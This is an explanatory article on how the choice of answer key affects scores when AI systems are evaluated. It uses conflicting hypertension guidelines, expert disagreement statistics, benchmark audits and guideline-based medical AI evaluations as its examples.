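# Choosing the reference standard for AI answers when experts, curricula and clinical authorities disagree

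## What a reference standard is and why authorities disagree

A reference standard is the source or procedure used to determine which of an AI system's answers count as correct. Researchers often call it the "ground truth", which suggests more certainty than most standards have. In medicine it may be anything from the diagnosis codes already in patients' charts to the agreed opinion of an expert panel, and the rigour varies just as widely, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*.

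The choice of reference standard matters because respectable standards disagree. The same answer can be right according to one source and wrong according to another, even when nobody has made a mistake.

### How an answer gets its score

An evaluator puts questions to the model, and a grader compares each answer with an answer key. The key holds the specific entries that the reference standard yields for those questions, such as the letter of the correct option or a sample correct answer. The grader gives a verdict on each answer, and the verdicts together make up the score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure, which anyone can use to compare several models.

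For multiple-choice questions the score is usually just the share of matches. Free text needs more machinery, most often a rubric: a list of criteria, often weighted, against which the grader checks the answer. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who adapted part of it for Japan, set out the arithmetic. Each criterion carries points, positive for content the answer ought to have and negative for errors and safety risks. The score for one case is

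score = (points of all criteria the answer meets) ÷ (sum of all positive points available)

and a model's overall score is the average over cases, cut off at 0 and 1. The grader there is an automated grader, meaning a language model that applies the key or rubric to another model's answers.

Human graders do not always agree with one another even when they hold the same rubric. In the Japanese project pairs of physicians judged independently whether a model's response met each criterion, and on 911 shared judgements they agreed 75.6% of the time. That is a measure of inter-rater agreement, how often independent judges give the same verdict. Some of it is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

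κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Hisada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items. The physicians' actual agreement was about halfway between that level and perfect agreement. A group of the authors, centred on the physicians among them, then settled the remaining differences. Adjudication is any procedure like this one that settles on a single label when judges disagree.

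### Truth, authority and key

What is true, what an authority states and what an answer key records can all differ, though they are easy to confuse. How much the risk of stroke rises with blood pressure is a fact about the world, whether or not anyone has measured it well. An authority is a body, document or group of people whose judgement an evaluator uses as a reference standard, and it can be wrong about such facts. The answer key contains what someone typed in, and that person can be mistaken about what the authority states.

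The last kind of slip can come from a very small difference in wording. In the American guideline on high blood pressure, a reading counts as "elevated" only if the lower number is under 80, and a lower number of exactly 80 counts as hypertension. The American College of Cardiology's news summary of the guideline, *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025), gives the elevated range as "120-129/80". An evaluator who built a key from the summary could easily classify 125/80 as elevated instead of hypertension, and would then mark down every model that answered according to the guideline.

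So a high score means that the AI's answers agree with the key. To infer that they also agree with the authority, we have to assume that the key copies it faithfully. To infer that they are true, we also have to assume that the authority is right and that the question has a true answer independent of what any authority decides. Many questions have no such answer, because authorities exist for different purposes.

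Scientists aim to describe the world, and the authority here is the scientific consensus, the position that nearly all researchers competent on a question hold on the basis of the evidence. A curriculum is meant to teach things in a sensible order. A curriculum standard is an official statement of what pupils should know at a given stage, and a mark scheme lists the answers that earn marks in an exam. In medicine, two doctors who see the same findings need to make roughly the same decisions about patients, so there are diagnostic criteria and clinical guidelines. Diagnostic criteria are published rules on which findings a diagnosis requires, and clinical guidelines are recommendations on diagnosis or treatment from medical societies and health agencies.

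Authorities change their positions for different reasons. Scientists ought to change theirs in response to new evidence about the matter itself. Curriculum writers might reorder a topic because pupils were getting lost, even if the science has not changed. A guideline committee will respond to a new trial, but it may also have reason to respond to the price of a drug or the rules of an insurance scheme. Because their jobs differ so much, these authorities can judge an answer differently without any of them being wrong.

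### One reading, three verdicts

Suppose a patient measures a blood pressure of 134/84 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and asks an AI system whether this is hypertension. The first number is the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and the second is the diastolic pressure, between beats.

In the United States, Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025) classify a blood pressure of 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic as stage 1 hypertension. Their *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure*, written for the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and other societies (ACC/AHA), replaced the 2017 edition and kept its categories.

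The European Society of Cardiology (2024), or ESC, defines hypertension as at least 140 systolic or 90 diastolic, and calls 120–139 systolic or 70–89 diastolic "elevated blood pressure". That edition is still current, since the society's *All ESC Practice Guidelines* includes 2026 titles on heart failure and kidney disease but nothing later than 2024 on hypertension.

The Japanese Society of Hypertension (JSH) issued its latest guideline in August 2025. In a radio talk, *Guideline for the Management and Treatment of Hypertension 2025*, guideline committee chair Yusuke Ohya (2025) explained that the committee had again defined hypertension as 140/90 and above, with 130–139 or 80–89 as a separate category of elevated pressure.

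| Guideline, current edition | Category for 134/84 | Mark for "Yes, this is hypertension" | Mark for "No, it is elevated but below hypertension" |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (ACC/AHA), 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | Right | Wrong |
| European (ESC), 2024 | Elevated blood pressure | Wrong | Right |
| Japanese (JSH), 2025 | Elevated blood pressure | Wrong | Right |

A rubric can make the gap in scores wider than right-or-wrong marking does. In an invented example, a key gives 5 points for naming the correct category, 3 for advising the patient to measure again on another day, and minus 4 for naming the wrong category. The model answers that this is stage 1 hypertension and that the patient should repeat the measurement. Under an American key it earns 8 of 8 points, a score of 1. With Japanese categories in the same rubric it earns 3 points and loses 4, for a score of −1/8. Hisada and colleagues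 list the replacement of American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones among the changes in their version, which is a localised answer key, one rewritten to fit the guidelines, law and practice of one country or community.

All three classifications use the word "elevated", but American clinicians use it only for 120–129 systolic with a diastolic below 80. A model that replies "elevated" to the patient with 134/84 is right in Europe and Japan but wrong in the United States. The American scheme is stricter for this patient, but the European one is stricter for a reading of 118/74, which is normal in the American table and elevated in the European one, where the elevated band begins at a diastolic of 70.

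A careful doctor would probably not answer yes or no. Jones and colleagues call for an average of at least two readings on each of at least two occasions, and they consider a single reading inadequate for clinical decisions. Where the patient took the reading also matters. A leaflet from Joetsu City, which reproduces the Japanese thresholds for its residents, gives 140/90 for the clinic and 135/85 for the home, so a home reading of 134/84 is one point below the threshold on both numbers. The best reply may be that one reading is not enough to decide, that this one is higher than ideal, and that the name for it depends on the country. A rubric could allow for that reply if its writer thought of it, but a yes-or-no answer key could not.

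### Shared evidence and a chosen cut-off

The American and European committees mostly read the evidence on risk the same way. Jones and colleagues describe the association between blood pressure and cardiovascular disease as continuous and graded, with risk roughly doubling for each 20 mmHg of systolic pressure. The European Society of Cardiology changed the title of its guideline from "arterial hypertension" to "elevated blood pressure and hypertension" to emphasize that risk is continuous. In Japan, Ohya said, people in the 130–140/80–90 range have about twice the cardiovascular disease of people at 120/80.

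A little arithmetic shows why such a curve cannot supply the cut-off. If risk doubles every 20 mmHg, then relative to a systolic pressure of 120 the risk at pressure *s* is

2^((*s* − 120)/20)

which for 134 comes to about 1.6. Moving from 129 to 130 multiplies risk by 2^(1/20), or about 1.035. So does moving from 139 to 140. Nothing happens at either number that does not happen at every other number in the range, and someone who wants a line has to bring in a further reason for putting it there.

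The committees give different kinds of reasons for their categories. Jones and colleagues write that theirs rest on a "pragmatic interpretation" of risk and of the benefit that trials have shown. The two European societies in the field kept 140/90, according to the review *European Hypertension Guidelines*, because the evidence that treatment helps is robust above that level. Evidence explains part of the disagreement only here, where the argument is about where trials have shown a benefit and how firmly. But accepting the evidence for benefit at lower pressures does not settle which pressures to call hypertension. The Thai hypertension society, in its *2024 Thai guidelines on the treatment of hypertension*, accepted that risk climbs from about 115/75 and that trials support lowering pressure below 130/80, but it kept 140/90 and renamed the band underneath "BP at risk".

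Ohya's explanation is the most candid. Japan's health check-ups and insured medical care already use 140/90, and the committee judged that a new number would confuse the public. It would consider changing the number once there was enough social consensus. Avoiding confusion is a good reason for a guideline committee to keep 140/90, but it should not affect an epidemiologist's estimate of stroke risk.

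Many people fall between the two thresholds. By the American definition, 46.7% of US adults had hypertension in 2017–2020. Lauder and colleagues (2025) report in *Blood Pressure Targets* that applying this definition worldwide would raise the prevalence of hypertension by 72% in relative terms, with the steepest increase in low-income countries. A committee that must consider clinics and budgets may reasonably weigh this. The threshold has also changed before. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, a historical review, records that in 1978 the World Health Organization set hypertension at 160/95 and called 140–160 systolic borderline, so the patient with 134/84 would not have counted even as borderline.

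Authorities disagree more about what to call hypertension than about how to treat it. In a commentary on the 2025 American *guideline for the prevention, detection, evaluation and management of high blood pressure*, European specialists found that recent guidelines mostly agree on who should receive drugs and on a target below 130/80 for most patients. The guidelines differ mainly on people at lower cardiovascular risk. The American committee recommends drugs for them if three to six months of changed habits fail to bring the pressure below 130/80, while the European societies reserve drugs in this range for people at high risk. According to the International Society of Hypertension's *ISH publishes new global hypertension practice guidelines* (2026), the Society now recommends medication, where resources allow, for most people with confirmed readings of 130–139/80–89, but still does not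 call them hypertensive.

How much the choice of reference standard matters depends partly on which question the evaluator asks. The three authorities clearly disagree on "Is 134/84 hypertension?", but they all answer yes to "Should someone with repeated readings of 134/84 try to bring them down?"

### Six kinds of disagreement

Blood pressure is a convenient example because the dispute over the cut-off is easy to isolate. Authorities have at least six kinds of disagreement, and the remedy depends on the kind.

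- Over facts: one clinician thinks that cuffless smartwatches measure blood pressure accurately enough to rely on, and the American committee thinks that they do not yet.
- Over where to draw a threshold: two committees accept the same risk curve, and one starts hypertension at 130 while the other starts it at 140.
- Over how to weigh benefits and harms: the American committee encourages patients to get their systolic pressure below 120, while the European Society of Hypertension advises against actively aiming there, as the European commentary notes.
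- Between jurisdictions: the right emergency number to give a patient with chest pain is 119 in Japan and a different one in Brazil.
- Between an old and a new edition: a diastolic pressure of 82 lay below the "high-normal" band in the International Society of Hypertension's 2020 guidelines and lies inside the "elevated" band that replaced it in 2026.
- Between a simplified and a full account: a school examiner may give the mark for electrons that circle the nucleus in shells, and a university examiner may refuse it.

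Better measurement alone could settle only disputes over facts. For example, a validation study would settle the one about the smartwatches. Conflicts between jurisdictions, editions or levels of detail often disappear once the question states the country, the date or the school year. They persist in evaluations largely because questions omit this information, as the patient's question about 134/84 does.

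Disagreements about thresholds and trade-offs are harder to settle, because more data would narrow them but not necessarily end them. Two committees can rely on the same trials and still differ on how many people it is worth treating to prevent one stroke, or on how much a patient's dislike of tablets should count. The European Society of Cardiology openly took that dislike into account when it set its treatment target, after patients said they preferred lifestyle changes to medication unless their blood pressure was in the hypertensive range.

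Real cases tend to mix these kinds of disagreement. The dispute over 134/84 is about a threshold, but the threshold differs between countries, and in the United States it has also differed between editions. According to NEJM Clinician, 140/90 was the American standard until the 2017 guideline lowered it. An evaluator can avoid these disagreements by asking whether 134/84 is hypertension *under the 2025 American guideline*, because that question has one uncontroversial answer. But the score then measures whether the model knows the American guideline, which is narrower than whether it gives good advice to a patient in Osaka or Lyon.

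## How wrong or disputed entries in the answer key change the score

A score counts matches with the answer key, so where the key is wrong, a model loses points for correct answers and gains points for making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. The undeserved points can do more harm than the lost ones, because they can rank a worse model above a better one.

### The score under an imperfect key

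Take questions with two options, such as yes and no. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model gets right and *r* the share of entries in the key that are right. The model's answer matches the key when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, since with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. If the model's errors have nothing to do with the key's errors, the chances multiply and

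measured score = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose the key is right on 85% of questions and the model is right on 95%. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% of questions and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%, so the model scores 81.5%. Even a perfect model would score only 85%.

A model that has learned to answer like the authority behind the key might give the key's answer 90% of the time, whether or not the key is right, and so score 90%. It would give the true answer when it follows a correct entry (0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765) or departs from a wrong one (0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015), so its actual accuracy would be 78%. On a leaderboard, it would score 8.5 points higher than a model that is 17 points more accurate. Training on the same textbooks and exam banks that the question writers used could unintentionally produce such a model.

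| Share of key entries that are right | Score of a model that is right 95% of the time | Score of a model that copies the key 90% of the time | How often the copying model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 97% | 92.3% | 90% | 87.6% |
| 85% | 81.5% | 90% | 78% |
| 70% | 68% | 90% | 66% |

The model that copies the authority scores higher than the accurate one when fewer than about 94% of the entries in the answer key are right.

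An evaluator who knows *r* can try to undo the damage by solving the formula for *a*:

*a* = (score − (1 − *r*)) ÷ (2*r* − 1)

For the accurate model, this gives back 95%. For the copying model, it gives an impossible 107% because that model's errors are not independent of the key's. Even without assuming independence, a model that scores above *r* must be matching wrong entries on at least (score − *r*) of all the questions, but evaluators seldom know *r*.

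The term 2*r* − 1 also shrinks real differences between models. At *r* = 0.85, two models whose true accuracies are 10 points apart appear 7 points apart, and at *r* = 0.5 the difference vanishes. Having more options changes little here. With four options and evenly spread errors, the accurate model scores 81% instead of 81.5%, because a wrong answer now matches a wrong key entry only when both are the same wrong option.

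### When the experts themselves are split

The formula assumes that each question has a true answer, which the key sometimes gets wrong. But for many medical judgements, the key is just the majority opinion of a group of doctors. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, worked out how well another doctor could score against such a key.

One model treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. If a share *p* of doctors gives the majority answer, another doctor with similar training gives it with probability *p*, so her expected score is also *p*. On 100 questions with *p* = 0.6, her chance of getting at least 80 right is about 1.6 in 100,000. With *p* = 0.9, it is 99%. Someone who guesses at random can expect 50% in both cases. The same expert therefore scores only a little above a guesser when doctors split 60/40, but far above one when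 90% of them agree.

Elangovan and colleagues tested how disputed entries affect scores, using 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists supplied the answer key and three others served as the human comparison. One task was to say whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On the 345 X-rays where all five agreed, the comparison radiologists were right 98% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. On the 50 where the five split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 5. Across all findings, an older model, Gemini 2.5, appeared to beat Gemini 3 on the split cases, though it was clearly worse on the unanimous ones.

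Their result on enlarged hearts is more dramatic but is based on less evidence. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a reader misses findings or reports ones that aren't there. Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, so they seemed about equal. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.70 and the model 0.35. But only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so reading a couple of them differently would have changed the scores a lot.

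Results should be reported separately for each level of expert agreement, with the number of cases at each level. For yes-or-no tasks, Elangovan and colleagues distrust conclusions from any overall score below 80% that lacks this breakdown. They also warn that adjudication does not make a disputed label certain. If two doctors disagree and a senior colleague decides, another senior colleague might have decided differently.

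They go too far, though, in claiming that 60% agreement limits the expected accuracy of every classifier, human or machine, to 60%. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of image positive. A randomly drawn panel of five will then have a positive majority 68% of the time. The formula from the start of this section applies, with "right" now meaning "the answer most radiologists favour". An individual radiologist has *a* = 0.60 and the panel has *r* = 0.68, so she matches the panel about 54% of the time. A system that always answers "positive" matches it 68% of the time, so it outscores her by predicting the majority answer, without detecting anything in the image that she misses.

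### What disagreement proves without a key

Even when nobody knows the right answers, disagreement puts a limit on how good the experts can be. If each question has one right answer, two experts who differ on it cannot both be right. Let them disagree on a share *d* of the questions. Between them they have made at least one error on each of those, so their average accuracy is at most

1 − *d*/2

The pairs of physicians in the Japanese HealthBench project, who agreed on 75.6% of their shared judgements, therefore cannot have averaged better than 87.8%.

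Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, generalizes this kind of reasoning. He counts how often each expert gave each answer, then works out which combinations of right and wrong answers are logically possible given those counts. The method applies to tests on any subject.

His example has 25 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, a grader picks the better answer or declares a tie. In his table of verdicts, the dataset's creators and the model GPT-4 disagreed on 11 of the 25 pairs, so their average accuracy could not exceed 78%. Scored against a separate vote of human experts, the creators got 14 right (56%) and GPT-4 got 12 (48%). Their average of 52% is well below the limit, partly because the experts had voted for a different verdict on 5 of the 14 pairs where the two graders agreed.

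Disagreement proves that at least one expert erred, but Corrada-Emmanuel is clear that the method can't detect a mistake that all of them share. The counts also can't show that a question has a right answer. He proposes that anyone who builds a key from disagreeing experts should at least publish the maximum average accuracy that their disagreements allow. This would take little effort, and readers might interpret "80% agreement" differently if they knew that it caps the experts' average accuracy at 90%.

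### Keeping only the questions with an agreed answer

The simplest remedy is to drop questions with disputed answers. Several well-known benchmarks of the early 2020s did some version of this. Their builders became stricter about agreement, but this did not always result in fewer errors in the answer key.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The researchers labelled the reference answers true or false themselves, then used two other people to check for disagreement. An outside validator chose between pairs of reference answers for 100 questions and disagreed with the labels on 7% of them. Another participant answered 250 questions. The researchers reworded 43 questions, 5.3% of the total, to make them less ambiguous, and estimated that careful readers would still dispute 2–6% of the labels. They accepted this so that they could include informal questions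 like those in everyday conversation, but cautioned that very small differences between models could come from the labels alone.

GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, relied on specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a question entered the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it got it wrong. That left 198 questions, or 44%. On the full set, experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field matched the key only 65% of the time, so requiring two correct experts was bound to exclude many questions.

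*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions, each required to have a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. One trainer wrote the question and answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if their answers matched. Together, the two trainers also had to cite at least two different websites. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and Wei and colleagues used the mismatches to estimate an error rate of about 3%. Some of the remaining problems came from conflicting sources. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

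Still, the two trainers were less independent than they seem, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. If both had read the same mistaken article, they would have agreed on the same wrong answer. *ListQA* (2026), a newer factual benchmark, has a similar limit. It audited 481 questions by comparing each reference answer with the Wikipedia table it came from, which can reveal copying errors in the key but not errors in the table itself.

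*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI gathered from specialists. A question went on to human review only if leading models failed it. The rules barred open-ended questions and matters of subjective interpretation, but reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than about five minutes.

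Selecting questions that a model fails raises the share with wrong entries in the answer key, because the model "fails" whenever its answer differs from the key, even if the key is wrong. This effect grows as the model improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong entries, and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model can correctly answer 10% of the questions, the selection keeps 855 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 5.5% are faulty. If it can answer 90%, the selection keeps only 95 sound questions and the same 50 faulty ones, so about a third are faulty.

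### What the audits found

Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and with 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed.

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers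 are wrong*. The 30% figure is not a pure error rate, because it depends on how the specialists and the AI agent interpreted the literature. Even so, if only half of the answers had clear support, small differences between models' scores on those questions meant little.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger effort from Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions repaired explanations or notation rather than answers, so the 1,143 are not all wrong entries. On the questions where the problem or the answer changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14.4% to 52.5% and from third place to first among the seven models with published scores. On the full set, the gains were mostly 8 to 10 points and the order of the models did not change.

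These corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by leading models to find suspect entries and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new key may still favour answers that models tend to give. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often the key marks it right, also fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions, and that change is harder to dismiss. The model had often been confident in answers that the old key marked wrong, as one would expect if many of those answers were right.

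Medical exam questions have similar problems, some of them trivial. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) includes an answer-key entry that assigns chewing to the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the trigeminal nerve controls it. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found a question that depended on a missing heart tracing and another whose four options read only "A", "B", "C" and "D".

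An answer key can also be out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) scored models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, first against the outdated answers and then against the latest ones. With no change in its knowledge, Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the latest answers, the largest such advantage of any model tested.

Audits often start from questions that models find difficult, which makes it hard to estimate how common bad entries are overall. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These questions were chosen so that GPT-4 missed 80% of them. The clinicians' answers matched the key only 51–59% of the time. The agreement rate alone cannot show whether the key was wrong, the questions were very hard, or the clinicians followed different standards, since some had trained in Britain,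 where practice differs from what an American exam assumes.

*From Small to Large* (November 2026) audited four medical benchmarks and twelve models. All twelve models missed 107 of the questions, and an AI auditor found the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. The four leading models disagreed on another 445 questions, and the auditor found fault with the key for 60 of those. Removing all 125 questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

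The audits give strong evidence that bad keys lower scores and weaker evidence that they reverse rankings. This may be partly because at least one model departed from the key on every question in those two groups. If all the models had learned the same mistake as the key's writers, they would all have been marked correct, and the question would have been in neither group. The audits would therefore have missed questions that give models undeserved points for repeating the key's mistakes.

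### What the filter costs

A test limited to questions with agreed answers doesn't measure whether a model explains disputes fairly or presents one side's view as settled. People ask disputed questions too. For example, SimpleQA's rules would exclude "Is 134/84 hypertension?" unless the writer named a guideline. Suppose competent doctors differ on 30% of patients' questions, and a model scores 95% on a test drawn only from the other 70%. The share of all questions that it handles well could be anything from 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on how it handles the disputed ones.

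The losses are also uneven across subjects. Among the questions that did not pass their first check, Zhai and colleagues found that experts could settle most of the answers in mathematics and biomedicine, but around two-thirds to three-quarters of those in engineering and in the humanities and social sciences stayed uncertain. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computing. Using only the verified questions would make the test more reliable but narrow the range of knowledge it covers.

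Deciding which entries are disputed also requires judgment. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark on British public health guidance, checked 800 of its questions for validity. It notes that judgments about how much context a question needs, and when a tempting wrong option becomes a second right answer, are partly subjective. Two reviewers checked each of the first 150 questions, and the group resolved their disagreements. Only one reviewer checked each of the other 650, so the decision about whether a question was ambiguous usually rested on one person's judgment.

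A small panel of reviewers also often misses disputes. If 80% of a profession holds one view and 20% another, two reviewers drawn at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. When they agree, the question passes as undisputed, nearly always with the majority's answer in the key, and the minority's answer is marked wrong. Five reviewers would all agree only 33% of the time. This problem applies to any filter based on reviewer agreement, including the one behind HealthBench's consensus criteria, and it is one reason some evaluators prefer to keep disputed questions and give credit for minority expert views.

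Reviewers are rarely chosen at random, either. Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports a recheck of MedQA by primary-care physicians, all working in the United States. They first answered each question without seeing the key, then judged whether the key was wrong or the question ambiguous. An American panel makes sense for an American exam, but it will tend to miss disputes between countries. Two American cardiologists who follow their national guideline would accept "Is 134/84 hypertension?" as having an agreed answer, but a Japanese colleague on the panel would probably get it removed.

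## Clinical guidelines as the answer key

When the reference standard is a clinical guideline, readers know whose opinion the answer key records. Most guidelines are public, so a reader who doubts an entry can look it up. They also have editions and dates, so an evaluator can tie the answer key to a specific version. The committees that write them normally review the research and explain how it supports their recommendations, which a panel of two or three reviewers rarely does.

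Guideline committees write for doctors, who can fill in what the text leaves out. Most recommendations come with conditions about age, severity, other illnesses or earlier treatment. To build a test, someone has to turn each recommendation into a patient case, a question and an expected answer, and they can make mistakes at every step.

### From monograph to test question

Google has automated most of this work. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) starts from BMJ Best Practice, which is a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients, not a guideline itself. Its editors combine the guidelines and research on each condition into one article, called a monograph, and add expert opinion where the evidence is limited. The researchers used 354 monographs from the US edition, plus 82 from the international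 edition on topics where the two editions give different advice.

First, the model Gemini 3 Flash converts each monograph into lists of competing diagnoses, tests and complications, plus a decision tree for treatment. The tree for atrial fibrillation, for example, has one branch for unstable patients, who need an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, and another for stable outpatients, who get drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. In these trees, "drug A or drug B" has to become two alternatives within one entry, "A and B" two separate entries, and "B if A fails" a further branch. If the model recorded "or" as "and", everyone who prescribed only one of two equivalent drugs would be penalised.

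Automatic rules then catch structural faults, such as a branch that ends without a treatment, and the language model compares the extracted records with the monograph in further passes. Any drug, dose or test missing from the monograph counts as an error in these passes, even if it is medically accurate. This rule is sensible for copying an authority faithfully, but the checks cannot catch the authority's own mistakes.

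Next, the model writes two to four patient scenarios for each extracted item or path through a tree, including textbook, atypical and borderline cases. Each scenario includes vital signs, test results and an expected plan. Software removes any mention of guidelines from the patient's story. A language model verifier checks that the details fit only the intended branch, and the system rewrites a failed scenario up to five times. This produced 32,621 scenarios. The researchers drew a core test of 3,200 from them, split equally between diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications. Specialist clinicians did not check the scenarios one by one.

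### Grading on four points

An automated grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares each answer with the expected plan and gives it a score from 1 to 4.

| Score | Category | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | The recommended plan, or a suitable alternative such as an equivalent drug |
| 3 | Minor deviation | A safe but suboptimal plan, such as one that omits routine monitoring |
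| 2 | Moderate deviation | A clinically significant omission without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening warning sign |

The main result, "adherence", is the share of answers that score 4.

On 200 AI-written plans, the grader gave the same score as a physician 89% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. These figures probably overstate how well the grader matches physicians' judgment. The researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same 200 plans, and the physicians confirmed or corrected ratings from an earlier version of the grader rather than scoring from scratch. Most of the plans were also good. Physicians gave 158 of them a 4, so a grader that gave every plan a 4 would have agreed with them 79% of the time.

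Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.67. Of the 42 plans that physicians scored below 4, the grader rated 13 as fully adherent. This leniency may matter little when comparing models, if it applies equally to all of them. It matters more for safety, and the sample included only one plan with a major deviation, far too few to show how reliably the grader catches dangerous advice.

Seven Gemini models scored between 71.6% and 83.1% on the core test without search or reference texts. The best model scored 92.4% with the whole monograph in its prompt and 96.2% with only the relevant section.

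Nine primary-care physicians also wrote plans for the 200 scenarios, and only 50.5% of their plans scored 4, compared with 81.5% of the AI's. The physicians seldom proposed anything dangerous and lost points mostly by leaving things out. More than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care rather than primary care. A doctor with limited time also spreads tests over several visits and skips those that are unlikely to help, while a model can list every test without such constraints. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that grading against detailed criteria may reward this kind of checklist. The 31-point difference therefore shows that the AI's plans contained more of what the monographs list, but not that patients would do better under them.

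### The same patient in two countries

For the 82 topics with two editions, the researchers looked for differences that would change what a clinician does, such as a different threshold, drug or dose. They ignored differences in vocabulary, such as "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol". From the differences they found, they produced 731 pairs of scenarios, each placing the patient once in the United States and once in another country, such as the United Kingdom. This design keeps both countries' answers side by side, unlike a localised answer key.

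One pair is about a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Under the US edition, she should start a statin because she has diabetes and is between 40 and 75. Under the international edition, she should not, because it follows Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which routinely offers statins from a risk of 10%.

Although the prompt named the patient's country, the models averaged 11.1 points higher on the US versions without further help. Bergamaschi and colleagues' other averages imply scores of about 69% for the US versions and 58% for the international ones. Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points and left the US score almost unchanged. Including the correct edition in the prompt raised the averages to 82.4% and 77.0%, narrowing the gap to 5.4 points.

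About half of the gap disappears once the models have the local text. The rest could arise because the models still follow American practice even with that text, or because the international scenarios are harder. The first explanation seems to account for at least part of it. Some answers included British details, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, but still applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment, so a patient in Leeds could easily mistake them for local advice.

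Scores fell sharply in both directions when the models received the wrong country's edition. The models evidently followed whichever text they were given, so a system that retrieves the wrong guideline can do worse than one that retrieves nothing.

Nobody has separately checked the grader against physicians on the regional scenarios. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect medicine in rich countries, and the international edition draws partly on US guidelines. The 11.1-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how models would score against guidelines from countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh.

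### Superseded editions

An answer key based on guidelines goes out of date quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, 140 of the US monographs, about 40% of the US topics in the collection, changed in ways that affect care. The researchers built 630 scenarios from these changes.

One case is about a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension by the American definition and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 8.4%. The older advice was to start drugs in such patients only if their risk was at least 10%. The 2025 American guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5% and changed the risk calculator, so a plan to start drugs, which used to be wrong, is now right.

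Without help, the models averaged 70.9% against the revised advice. Web search added 4.6 points, and the revised monograph added 15. With the superseded monograph, every model scored well below its unaided score.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines these mistakes more closely with 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a change between two editions of the same organisation's guideline. The options are the current advice, the superseded advice, two plausible answers that match neither edition, and "I don't know". GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the superseded advice 15.1% and one of the other two wrong answers 2.9%. When it chose a wrong treatment, it chose the superseded one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers.

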